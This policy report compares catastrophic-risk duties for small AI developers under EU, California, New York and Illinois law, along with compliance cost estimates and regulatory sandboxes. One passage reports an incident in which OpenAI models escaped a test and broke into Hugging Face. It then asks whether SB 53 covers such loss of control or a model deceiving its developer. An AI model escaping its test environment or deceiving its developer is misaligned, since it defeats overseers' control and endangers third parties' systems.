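# Helping Small AI Developers Comply with Catastrophic-Risk Rules Instead of Exempting Them

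## Which duties does a small AI developer face, and what are the alternatives to exempting it?

Catastrophic-risk laws require developers of the most capable AI models to assess, reduce, document and report risks of mass harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. The European Union imposes these duties through its 2024 AI Act. California passed its own law in 2025, and New York and Illinois have since passed laws that closely resemble California's.

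Much of the cost of obeying these laws is a fixed compliance cost, roughly the same for a start-up of forty people as for a company of forty thousand. A firm has to write the safety documents, run the tests and answer the regulator whatever it earns. Legislators have often responded with exemptions, which free a developer from a duty because of its size. They could instead use support measures, which keep the duty but make it cheaper to meet. Governments have begun to try this with regulatory sandboxes (schemes in which a firm develops or tests a product for a limited time under a plan agreed with the regulator), official templates, publicly funded computing and shared testing by outside evaluators.

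How much a support measure can achieve depends on which duties a small developer has, and these differ greatly between the EU and California.

### The four laws

All four laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model, as a proxy for identifying dangerous models. Before training, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, but nobody can yet examine the model's abilities.

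The AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks and that other firms can build into their products. Article 53 requires every provider (the Act's term for a firm that puts a model on the market) to produce technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The catastrophic-risk duties, in Article 55, apply only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The provider then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and it may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk.

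Article 55 sets four duties. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, and protect the model and the hardware behind it against theft and attack. Finally, it must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The article contains no revenue or headcount test, so a company with twelve employees that trains a model past 10^25 operations has the same duties as Google. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a firm with a turnover of €20 million, the maximum is therefore three quarters of a year's sales, although the Commission must keep any fine proportionate.

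The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, sets a computing threshold ten times higher and adds a revenue test. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning (training on graded attempts). The developer must itself use, or intend to use, that much computing, so a start-up that adapts somebody else's model with a modest amount of extra training appears to fall outside the definition. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, together with that of companies under common control, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

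Most of the duties fall on large developers. They must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" covering ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which they would treat a model as dangerous, the mitigations they would then apply, the security of unreleased models, their use of outside assessors and the risks from using a model inside the company. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of internal-use risks, by default every three months. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It prescribes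 no particular test, and each developer chooses its own thresholds and is then accountable for keeping to them.

The list for a frontier developer with little revenue is much shorter. It must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a model, with seven items:

- its website
- a way to contact it
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- the intended uses
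- any general restrictions on use

The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It may not silence or punish employees with safety responsibilities who report a danger, and it must tell them their rights.

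The civil penalty section of SB 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers. A small developer that failed to report an incident would break the law but face no fine under that section. It might still be sued, since California's unfair competition law lets the Attorney General sue over unlawful business practices in general, and SB 53's whistleblower chapter lets employees sue.

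New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators rewrote it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, and the amending text published by the New York State Senate repeats California's statement of intent almost word for word. According to IRMI, a reference publisher for the insurance industry, the act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in New York. It uses the same 10^26 threshold as California's law and has separate rules for frontier developers and large frontier developers. Its deadline for incident reports is 72 hours, much shorter than California's.

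Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely track those of California and New York, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The main difference is that Illinois requires an annual audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other states does, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audit requirement applies only to large frontier developers.

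| Law | Training operations | Revenue test | Distinctive duty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Above 10^25 (a presumption) | None | Evaluation and adversarial testing of the model | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million | Published framework that the developer must follow | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million | Incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
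| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million | Annual independent audit, from 2028 | January 2027 |

A small developer of a very capable model has the full set of catastrophic-risk duties in Europe but only a limited version of them in California. This difference affects the choice between exemption and support, because help with writing a framework reduces a small firm's compliance burden only where the firm has to write one.

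### Models and products

European policy has offered small firms a good deal of help, but almost none of it concerns Article 55. The AI Act regulates models and AI systems, the finished products, in separate chapters. A high-risk AI system is a product for a sensitive use, such as sorting job applications or steering a medical device. Its provider must run a risk-management process, keep technical records, provide for human oversight and operate a quality management system. National authorities supervise most of these products, while the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models.

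A thirty-person firm that sells software for ranking job applicants, and has never trained a large model, has a high-risk system. Another firm of the same size has a model with systemic risk, because it trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^25 operations and sells access to it. A concession written for the first firm does not help the second.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus" that amended the AI Act in July 2026, eases the Act's rules for AI systems. It extends a simplified quality-management duty from microenterprises to all small and medium-sized providers of high-risk systems. It shortens the registration entry for certain products that avoid the high-risk label, and it lets the AI Office open a sandbox for AI systems with priority access for smaller firms. Its preamble attributes the heavier-than-expected burden to late technical standards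 and late national authorities, both of which concern the product rules.

The regulation uses two Commission recommendations to define small companies. A small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) has fewer than 250 staff and either an annual turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet total of at most €43 million. A small mid-cap (SMC) is too large to be an SME but has fewer than 750 staff and either an annual turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet total of at most €129 million. EU legislators added the SMC class because a growing company would otherwise lose all its concessions as soon as it stopped being an SME.

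A firm needs to meet only one of the two financial limits, so an AI laboratory with 200 staff, €10 million in sales and €1 billion of investors' money in the bank can pass as an SME. Large stakes held by venture capital funds do not usually change this, provided the funds do not control the company. California's test also leaves out investors' money because it uses revenue alone. SB 53 gives the state a way to correct this. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions so that "large" captures "well-resourced" developers. The two systems also classify some mid-sized firms differently. A company with €300 million in revenue and a €200 million balance sheet exceeds both of the SMC's financial limits, so it is too big for the European size classes, but it still counts as small in California.

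### Training runs under 10^26 operations

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published figures that cast doubt on the 10^26-operation threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that pushed the frontier of capability, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) says this count includes reinforcement learning and quotes Anthropic's remark that many of the models used "considerably less". Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's biggest models to have used more.

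Under SB 53, one training run above 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer, but the framework, transparency reports and incident reports concern only its models above that threshold. A developer could publish a framework and still have several state-of-the-art models that the law does not cover. A small company that uses efficient methods and never crosses the threshold would have no duties under SB 53, not even the seven-item report. In the EU, the same company would have to comply with all of Article 55 as soon as it passed 10^25.

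Not every start-up can now reach the frontier cheaply. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. A newcomer without Anthropic's methods may need much more computing for the same result, though such methods do spread to other developers.

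McCandlish also argued that a 10^26 cutoff on its own misses capable models. His example was an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's own models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). He said that reliance on the threshold had left the incident outside the rules, but the threshold may not have been the only reason. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that hurt nobody would have to qualify on other grounds, such as the model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

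Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a compute threshold of 10^25 operations for the models of large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that a 10^25 threshold could impose costs on smaller developers and favor better-funded laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He put leading models at around 10^27 operations, which is hard to reconcile with what Kaplan disclosed four days later. His worry about small firms is fair if a legislature lowers the compute threshold and drops the revenue test. If it keeps the revenue test, as the June proposal seems to, the extra duties apply to companies like Anthropic and little changes for small firms.

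Lawmakers could also stop using compute to decide which developers a law covers. Kaplan favours measuring what a finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it contributes to building its successors, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. He is discussing when laboratories should slow down, but lawmakers could use the same measures for this purpose. A small developer would then have to pay for testing just to find out whether the law applied to it. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider whether a developer can know its status before training begins and whether outsiders can verify it.

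### Exemption, reduced duty or support

Exemption is the simplest option because the state has nothing to administer and the firm has no rules to learn. The California legislature justified its revenue threshold by the wish to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", which is reasonable as long as small companies are in fact behind. In the same findings, it conceded that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be needed. The first argument against exemption is that a catastrophe that kills fifty people is just as bad when the developer is small. Exemption also means that a frontier developer owes the framework, the risk summaries and the quarterly reports all at once in the year after its revenue passes $500 million.

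Under a reduced duty, a small firm must do less than a large one but is not exempt. Examples are the seven-item report in California's SB 53 and the EU's simplified quality management system. The firm stays in contact with the regulator and builds habits it will need later. But a reduced duty can leave out the part that matters. The public SB 53 report lists the languages a model supports, but not whether anyone checked if the model would help with nerve agents.

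Support keeps the duty unchanged and lowers the cost of meeting it. SB 53 also includes some support, since it provides for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, once the state funds the work. Support is the only option that could let a twelve-person company meet Article 55 in full without a large company's budget. It also demands the most from governments, which have to pay for it, staff it and make sure it is run honestly. And it may not lower the cost of the expensive parts of a duty. For example, a good template does not make it much cheaper to secure a model against a foreign intelligence service.

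### Telling support from a quiet exemption

A measure's name does not reliably show whether it helps firms comply or exempts them. A sandbox can be a place where a firm learns to comply or one where the rules stop applying, and the legislation for both might read much the same. Four questions help distinguish compliance support from exemption.

The obvious way to tell help with compliance from an exemption is to check whether the measure changes what the developer must do. A template that puts the same risk assessment into a clearer order leaves the developer's duties intact, while one that drops the section on biological weapons reduces them, even if both save the firm the same number of hours. Some such reductions may be worth making when a firm would otherwise ignore the rule altogether, but an honest government would defend them as reductions in the developer's duties.

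Illinois requires an outside auditor to verify a developer's compliance. If a later amendment let smaller firms audit themselves, the statute's safety measures would still apply to them, but no independent party would know whether they had taken any of them.

Legislators postponed enforcement of the RAISE Act to January 2027, which gave developers longer to prepare but also let them release models before the duties applied. A delay for small firms would have the same effects. A risk assessment also needs to come before release, because one finished six months afterward cannot stop a dangerous release.

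The last option is to reduce the penalty for failing to comply. The AI Act caps product-related fines at the lower of two amounts for SMEs and at the higher for larger firms. California goes further by exempting small frontier developers from its act's civil penalty for failing to report incidents, though they must still report the same incidents as large developers, to the same office and by the same deadline.

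## How much does compliance cost a small developer, and does it keep firms out?

Compliance costs may well keep a small company from releasing an AI product in a sensitive field, but they probably don't determine whether a company starts training frontier models, because computing and researchers cost far more. Published estimates support this distinction, although many come from people with a stake in the answer, and none of the estimates for model developers includes the cost of security.

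### Why the same bill weighs more on a small firm

A firm can spread the cost of one set of safety documents across all its customers, so the cost per sale falls as the firm grows. Commission staff wrote in the AI Act's April 2021 impact assessment that a large company can also spread the effort of learning the rules, including lawyers' fees, over many products, and that it has more money. By their figures, the average SME adds €174,000 of value a year, a firm with fewer than ten employees adds €69,000, and a large enterprise adds €71.6 million. A €7,000 compliance bill is therefore 4% of a year's value added for the average SME, 10% for the smallest firms and 0.01% for the large enterprise.

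Being large helps a company less than these percentages suggest, because it incurs most of the AI Act's product costs again for each new product. A company with fifty high-risk products has to document all fifty.

### The entry condition

A firm enters a market if the return it expects at least covers its costs. Write R for the expected return, K for the cost of computing and staff, and C for the cost of compliance. The firm enters if

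R ≥ K + C

If entering the market costs a firm K before compliance, and compliance costs C, then compliance keeps out only firms that expect a return between K and K + C. Firms that expect less than K would stay out even without the rules, and firms that expect more than K + C enter anyway. Support worth s reduces the return a firm needs to K + C − s, and an exemption reduces it to K.

The exemption also allows whatever harm the duty prevented, at every exempt firm. Suppose ten small firms would have entered and complied, and an exemption attracts two more. The market gains two firms, but none of the twelve has to comply. Support would also go to the ten firms that didn't need it, but that wastes only money. Commission staff rejected an exemption for small makers of high-risk products partly because a small software firm can reach millions of people, according to the European Commission's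 *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021).

The condition doesn't account for whether a firm has cash when it needs it. A start-up may expect to earn back K + C over five years and still fail because it must pay C before its first sale and cannot borrow the money. Early financial help can therefore be worth more to a small firm than the same sum paid later.

### A worked example

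Suppose that compliance costs every firm $4 million. This number is an assumption, and a high one next to the estimates below.

| Firm | K | C as a share of K | Return needed to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product start-up | $2 million | 200% | $6 million |
| Model developer | $150 million | 2.7% | $154 million |
| Large laboratory | $5 billion | 0.08% | $5.004 billion |

A product start-up that expects to earn $3 million would enter without the rule and stay out with it. Support would have to cover at least $3 million of the $4 million compliance cost for the start-up to enter. For the model developer, that cost changes the decision only if the expected return falls between $150 million and $154 million. Nobody can forecast the sales of an unbuilt model that closely, so a developer that drops out over $4 million would probably have dropped out for some other reason.

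The $150 million is plausible for a model above California's threshold, since *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that training with 10^26 operations costs around $100 million.

The relative burden is therefore heaviest on product makers, which have no catastrophic-risk duties.

Several kinds of evidence would overturn the conclusion about model developers. One is a much lower budget, K. With the compliance cost, C, at $4 million, compliance reaches 10% of K when K falls to $40 million, and 40% when it falls to $10 million. Anthropic's figures on its 2026 models suggest this could happen if newcomers can learn to train as efficiently. Another is audited accounts showing that a small developer spent $15 million or more on compliance, which would be at least 10% of a $150 million budget. It would also count as evidence if developers repeatedly stopped training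 just short of 10^25 operations, or withdrew models from Europe and disclosed their accounts to show why. For product makers, the conclusion would weaken if most start-ups already had the required management systems because their customers insist on them.

### Estimates for products

Most of the official numbers concern high-risk AI systems and are based on one study. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Commission by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies, estimated the time each new requirement would take and converted it into money. Commission staff then compared the results with an assumed development cost of €170,000 per system.

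The staff's figures are €2,763 for data, €4,390 for documentation, €3,627 for information to users, €10,733 for robustness and accuracy, and €7,764 for human oversight. They total €29,277, or 17% of €170,000. This is almost certainly the source of the best-known figure about the AI Act. The 17% applies only to a firm that does none of these things already.

The Commission's headline estimate is far lower, at €6,000 to €7,000 per system, because its staff excluded several items. They assigned the cost of human oversight to the customer who uses the system and left out robustness work for companies that already follow good practice. That left €10,780, from which they subtracted about a third for work that firms would do anyway. The staff put the result at 4–5% of development cost, but their own figures give 3.5–4.1%. Where the law requires an outside body to review the documents, the review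 adds €3,000 to €7,500.

These sums are all small, and none includes the cost of a quality management system, the written procedures a firm uses to control how it designs, tests and monitors its products. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) estimates that setting one up from nothing costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. For a start-up with a single €170,000 product, the set-up cost alone is 114% to 194% of K, and the top of that range is close to the 200% in the worked example. With five such products, it would be 23% to 39%.

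The public dispute over the AI Act's cost was largely about this item. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, put the cost to a smaller firm with a high-risk system at up to €400,000. CEPS replied that he had probably added the top of its range for set-up costs to a year's maintenance costs. It also objected that the €31 billion estimate applied the 17% to all AI investment, when CEPS expected only about a tenth of systems to count as high-risk.

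CEPS was right about the €31 billion, but its correction weakens the €400,000 estimate less, because a firm with no quality management system could plausibly face that cost. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff defended leaving out the cost of setting up such a system because most companies making AI systems already have these procedures. That is plausible for a maker of medical devices, but much less so for a software company founded last year. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, also objected that new firms would have to build the system before they could sell anything.

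The impact assessment also concluded that the rules would not create a barrier to entry for SMEs, partly because of support such as sandboxes and free testing facilities. Yet it conceded that nobody could accurately determine the monetary value of that support, so s in the entry condition was unknown. Its headline cost estimate also left out the largest part of C. The conclusion holds for firms that already have a quality system, but the assessment gave no good reason to extend it to firms that don't.

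Newer figures haven't settled the question. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal to amend the Act, estimated that simplified paperwork would save small mid-caps €2,000 per system, a quarter of the roughly €8,000 that documents and user information cost. It also estimated that letting all SMEs use a simplified quality management system would help about 7,000 companies, but it gave no euro value for this concession, which is the one most likely to change a start-up's decision.

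The same document estimates that compliance costs would rise by 34% if firms had to comply before technical standards were ready. The estimate comes from a survey with 44 replies, nearly half of them from companies with more than 750 employees. Of those who answered the cost question, 20% expected a rise above 80%, 13% expected 50–80%, 27% expected 20–50%, and the rest could not say. The average is 34% only if the Commission counted everyone who could not say as expecting no rise. Without them, it would be about 57%. The percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so the question probably had 15 or 30 respondents, which is too few to support either average.

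The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million. Savings on documents for small mid-caps make up €2.5 million of that, under 1%. More than half comes from dropping a general duty to train staff in AI, which applied even to companies that only use it. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* called the savings estimates for the wider package overly simplistic and one-sided.

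Industry estimates are higher. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine that favours looser rules, estimates that a firm of 50 adding AI to an already regulated product would spend €320,000 to €600,000 initially and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. The bottom of that initial range is close to the top of CEPS's, so the estimates differ by a factor of about two when both include a quality system. Even the lower figures are a serious expense for a company that size.

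### Estimates for model developers

There is much less evidence on the cost of catastrophic-risk duties. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) comes closest to estimating it for the duties in Article 55. The non-profit, which wanted stricter rules, estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, the most demanding text then under negotiation. It assumed that a developer would need five extra people on San Francisco salaries for three months to evaluate a model trained with 10^24 operations, and that each tenfold increase in computing would lengthen the work by a third. It added the cost of external evaluation and a flat €360,000 for documents and quality management.

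The Future Society's assumptions imply total compliance costs of roughly €820,000 at 10^24 operations, €1 million at 10^25 and €1.4 million at 10^26. It reported these as 1.34%, 0.42% and 0.07% of the investment in the model. These percentages understate the burden because The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips and ignored their remaining value. This put the investment in a 10^26 model at almost €2 billion, about twenty times the $100 million estimate. With the $100 million estimate, compliance is about 1.4% of K, which still would not determine whether a firm enters the market.

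Compliance is a heavier burden at the EU's own threshold of 10^25 operations. If the price of computing scales with the number of operations, a run of that size costs around $10 million. Thirty researchers add $6 million, which brings K to about $16 million. The Future Society's €1 million is about 6% of that, and the worked example's $4 million is 25%. A small European laboratory just above the threshold therefore faces a burden somewhere between the product start-up's and the frontier developer's, and could benefit from help with compliance.

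The Future Society's €1 million estimate may also be too low for such a laboratory. The organisation assumed that every affected company already had a testing team, which five extra people would join. That was reasonable for OpenAI and Google, but a newcomer would have to hire the original team as well.

The main estimate for New York comes from Rinehart (2025), *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, published by the American Enterprise Institute. Rinehart asked leading language models to read the RAISE bill and estimate the hours of work it would require. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, about half to one and a third full-time jobs, and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart took the wide range as a sign that the cost was uncertain. The method is weak, since the models had no compliance records to learn from. But at an assumed $150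 an hour, even the highest first-year estimate comes to about $420,000, or 0.4% of a $100 million training run. That is smaller than The Future Society's estimate, even though Rinehart opposes the bill.

His estimate is also for the original bill, which never took effect. That bill required outside audits and, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), covered companies that had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. Under the rewritten law, a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must provide a transparency report and meet a few other requirements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

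The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers state spending, such as enforcement of the whistleblower rules, but not developers' costs. A small frontier developer has so few obligations under that law that compliance probably takes a few weeks of one person's time. The voluntary Code of Practice for Article 55 of the EU AI Act gives no figure either. Its drafters wrote only that the work "merits significant investment of time and resources", according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

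### Five kinds of cost

Each support measure applies to only part of the compliance cost, C, which a single total would not show. The product figures below come from the impact assessment and CEPS. The model figures come from The Future Society, except for the staff hours, which are Rinehart's.

| Cost | High-risk product | Very large model | Support that could lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | Up to €10,780 per product; €193,000–330,000 for a new quality system | €360,000 | Templates, guidance, technical standards |
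| Testing | Up to €10,733 | €362,500–644,000 | Sandboxes and test facilities for products; public compute for models |
| Outside assessment | €3,000–7,500 | About €100,000–410,000 | Shared evaluators, lower fees for small firms |
| Security | No separate figure | No figure | Secure public compute, for part of the work |
| Standing staff | No separate figure | 1,070–2,810 hours in the first year | Advice from the regulator, to a limited extent |

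Paperwork costs are the easiest to reduce, because one good template can serve every firm. Free legal advice has a limited effect, because Commission staff noted that learning the rules accounts for only a small part of compliance costs, and most of the rest is doing the work the rules require. The largest cost for a product start-up is the quality system, and the Commission has promised guidelines on which parts smaller firms may simplify.

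Free computing time makes it cheaper to run a model through thousands of trials, but skilled people still have to design the trials and interpret the results. The Future Society's figure for internal testing consists entirely of salaries. Sharing outside evaluators is more promising because the same specialists can work for several developers in turn. The Commission's original proposal also required the bodies that assess high-risk products to consider a firm's size when setting fees.

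Security is the biggest gap in the estimates. Article 55 covers it, but The Future Society priced only evaluation, documentation and quality management. If protecting a model against capable thieves costs a small developer tens of millions of dollars, the 2.7% in the worked example is far too low, and compliance costs could keep small developers out after all.

The cost of keeping staff ready to handle incidents is hard to measure in hours. Under the Code of Practice, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death in which its model was involved. A large company can give this work to a team that already works in shifts. A company of twelve has to train one or two engineers in advance and take them off other work whenever an incident occurs. A reporting form from the AI Office would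 save them some hours of writing, but they would still have to find out what happened.

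## What can a small developer do in a regulatory sandbox?

A small firm in an EU regulatory sandbox builds and tests its product under the regulator's supervision, and it can ask the regulator legal questions before selling it. If the firm follows an agreed plan, the regulator does not fine it for breaking the AI Act while in the sandbox. At the end, the firm receives a report that later inspectors must take into account. Once the product goes on sale, all the usual duties apply.

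The EU AI Act's regulatory sandboxes suit makers of high-risk products. Developers of models with systemic risk get much less from them, because the sandboxes cover AI systems, while the catastrophic-risk duties apply to models. Texas and Utah run schemes that look similar but lift rules or penalties.

### Getting a place

Suppose the thirty-person firm that sells software for ranking job applicants wants to add a feature that interviews candidates by voice, but can't tell how closely a human must check the scores. It can apply to its national sandbox, alone or with an employer that plans to use the product. The authority must answer within three months.

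Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording of the sandbox articles, 57 to 59. They leave much of the procedure to the Commission, which published a draft regulation in December 2025 and adopted the final one on 10 November 2026. The draft, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), admitted only systems that were not yet on the market or were about to change substantially. Authorities had to weigh at least five points when choosing among applicants:

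- whether legal or practical obstacles mean that the firm needs a sandbox
- how much regulators could learn from the project
- its benefit to the public
- its maturity and economic viability
- how innovative it is

The final regulation's preamble discusses much the same points, according to *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), an entry on Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law. The preamble counts a new way of complying with the law as innovation and lets authorities consider how many projects they have the staff to handle.

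Most of these criteria favour interesting projects over firms that need help. A start-up with an ordinary product and no money for lawyers may gain the most from free advice, yet it would score badly on novelty and on what the regulator could learn. SMEs get priority, but only if they already meet the criteria and have an office or branch in the EU.

SMEs take part for free, unless the project causes exceptional costs, which the authority must announce in advance. Other companies may have to pay the actual cost of taking part. Small mid-caps (SMCs) have priority only in the sandbox that the AI Office may open, and the preamble does not list them among the firms that get in free.

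### The plan and the tests

The firm and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan. Under the December 2025 draft, the plan had to include an end date, the project's objectives, the relevant parts of the AI Act and safeguards against the risks of testing. The hiring firm might plan to have 200 volunteers take a practice interview, have two recruiters review every score, and compare the results for native and non-native speakers.

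While the firm develops and tests the product, the authority advises it on risks and on how to meet the Act's requirements. If the product uses personal data, the data protection authority takes part too. The sandbox plan may include tests on real job applicants, and since the 2026 amendment the firm has not needed a separate procedure to plan them. The authority can suspend the tests, or end the firm's participation, if it finds a significant risk that nobody can effectively reduce. It must then inform the AI Office.

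Article 59 also relaxes data protection law for some projects. A developer working on disease detection, for example, may reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose if anonymous data would not be enough and the developer keeps the personal data isolated and deletes it afterwards. The article covers only public-interest work in health, the environment, energy, transport and public services, so it would not help the hiring firm.

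A firm that doesn't get a place in a sandbox can still test on real people under Article 60. It submits a plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law requires an explicit decision. This route already covered sensitive uses such as hiring, and the 2026 amendment extended it to AI in products such as medical devices. The amendment also added Article 60a, which lets member states set up similar testing schemes for vehicles and aircraft. Article 60 gives no protection from fines, so the sandbox is safer for a firm that is unsure whether its test is lawful.

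### The exit report

At the end of the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on what the firm did, the results and the lessons. The firm can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed successfully. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess certain high-risk products, must take both documents "positively into account" and speed up their assessments to a reasonable extent.

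Neither document is an approval. EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), from the European Parliament's research service, explains that a firm following an official EU technical standard is presumed to comply with the rules the standard covers. Leaving a sandbox creates no such presumption, and the firm must still complete and sign its own assessment.

The benefit of a sandbox depends on the product. A medical device usually needs an assessment by a notified body, and the sandbox's exit report could shorten it. The AI Act lets makers of hiring software assess their own products, so they have no outside assessment to speed up. For them, the report is mainly evidence to show inspectors later.

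### Fines, damages and savings

The authorities may not fine a participant for infringing the AI Act if the participant keeps to the plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection covers other laws only if the authority responsible for them was actively involved and gave guidance. The hiring firm therefore needs to involve the data protection authority from the start if it wants protection from data protection fines.

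This concession is smaller than it looks. The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The Act therefore poses little risk to a firm that tests its software only in its own office, with or without a sandbox. The fines are also modest for a small company. For most breaches of the product rules, an SME's fine is capped at the lower of €15 million and 3% of its turnover, which is €90,000 for a hiring firm with €3 million in sales.

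Participants remain liable for damage to third parties, so taking part in a sandbox does not replace insurance. If the voice interview harms a candidate during the trial and the candidate has a claim under national law, the firm must pay compensation even if it followed the authority's advice exactly.

A place in a sandbox saves little of the costs that the Commission and CEPS estimated. Even if free facilities and advice removed the whole €10,733 that Commission staff estimated for robustness and accuracy work, the saving would be less than 6% of €193,000, the lowest CEPS estimate for setting up a new quality management system. Legal certainty is probably worth more. A firm that learns early that it needs only one human reviewer, when its lawyers had recommended three, saves two salaries every year.

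### How many firms have used one

Few small developers have taken part in a regulatory sandbox. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that Spain opened its sandbox in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. The Spanish AI authority used the experience to write compliance guidelines, which it published that December. Firms that never applied can read them, so the sandbox may have helped far more than 12 developers.

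In August 2025, Spain was the only EU member state with a working AI sandbox, according to a count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern, cited by Marcelin. Five more were building one, four had declared that they would, and 16 had announced nothing. The count covers 26 of the 27 member states. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes a simulated sandbox that began in May 2025 and produced a final report in March 2026. A simulation can reveal problems in the procedure, but it doesn't show whether firms would find a real sandbox worth their time. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern 2025) names attractiveness to developers as one of three main challenges, along with the capacity of the authorities and coordination between them.

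The European Union's amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the deadline for every member state to have a sandbox running from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. Member states may still meet this requirement jointly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they compared their experience with sandboxes on 18 November 2026 at a meeting of the AI Board, where they coordinate how the Act is applied.

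Countries now have until 2 August 2027 to open a sandbox, and the rules for hiring software and other sensitive uses apply from 2 December 2027. A firm that applies to a sandbox on 2 August may have to wait until 2 November for an answer, one month before the rules apply. Unless its country opens a sandbox early, as Spain did, it can't finish a project in time. Firms with AI in regulated products such as medical devices have until August 2028.

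Capacity may be a bigger problem. If all 27 member states hosted 12 systems each, as Spain did, they would have places for 324. The Commission expects about 7,000 companies to benefit from the simplified quality management rules for SMEs, so one round of sandboxes would reach fewer than 5% of that number. A sandbox with 12 places can help regulators find out which rules confuse firms, but sandboxes can't be the main form of help for small developers unless governments hire many more supervisors.

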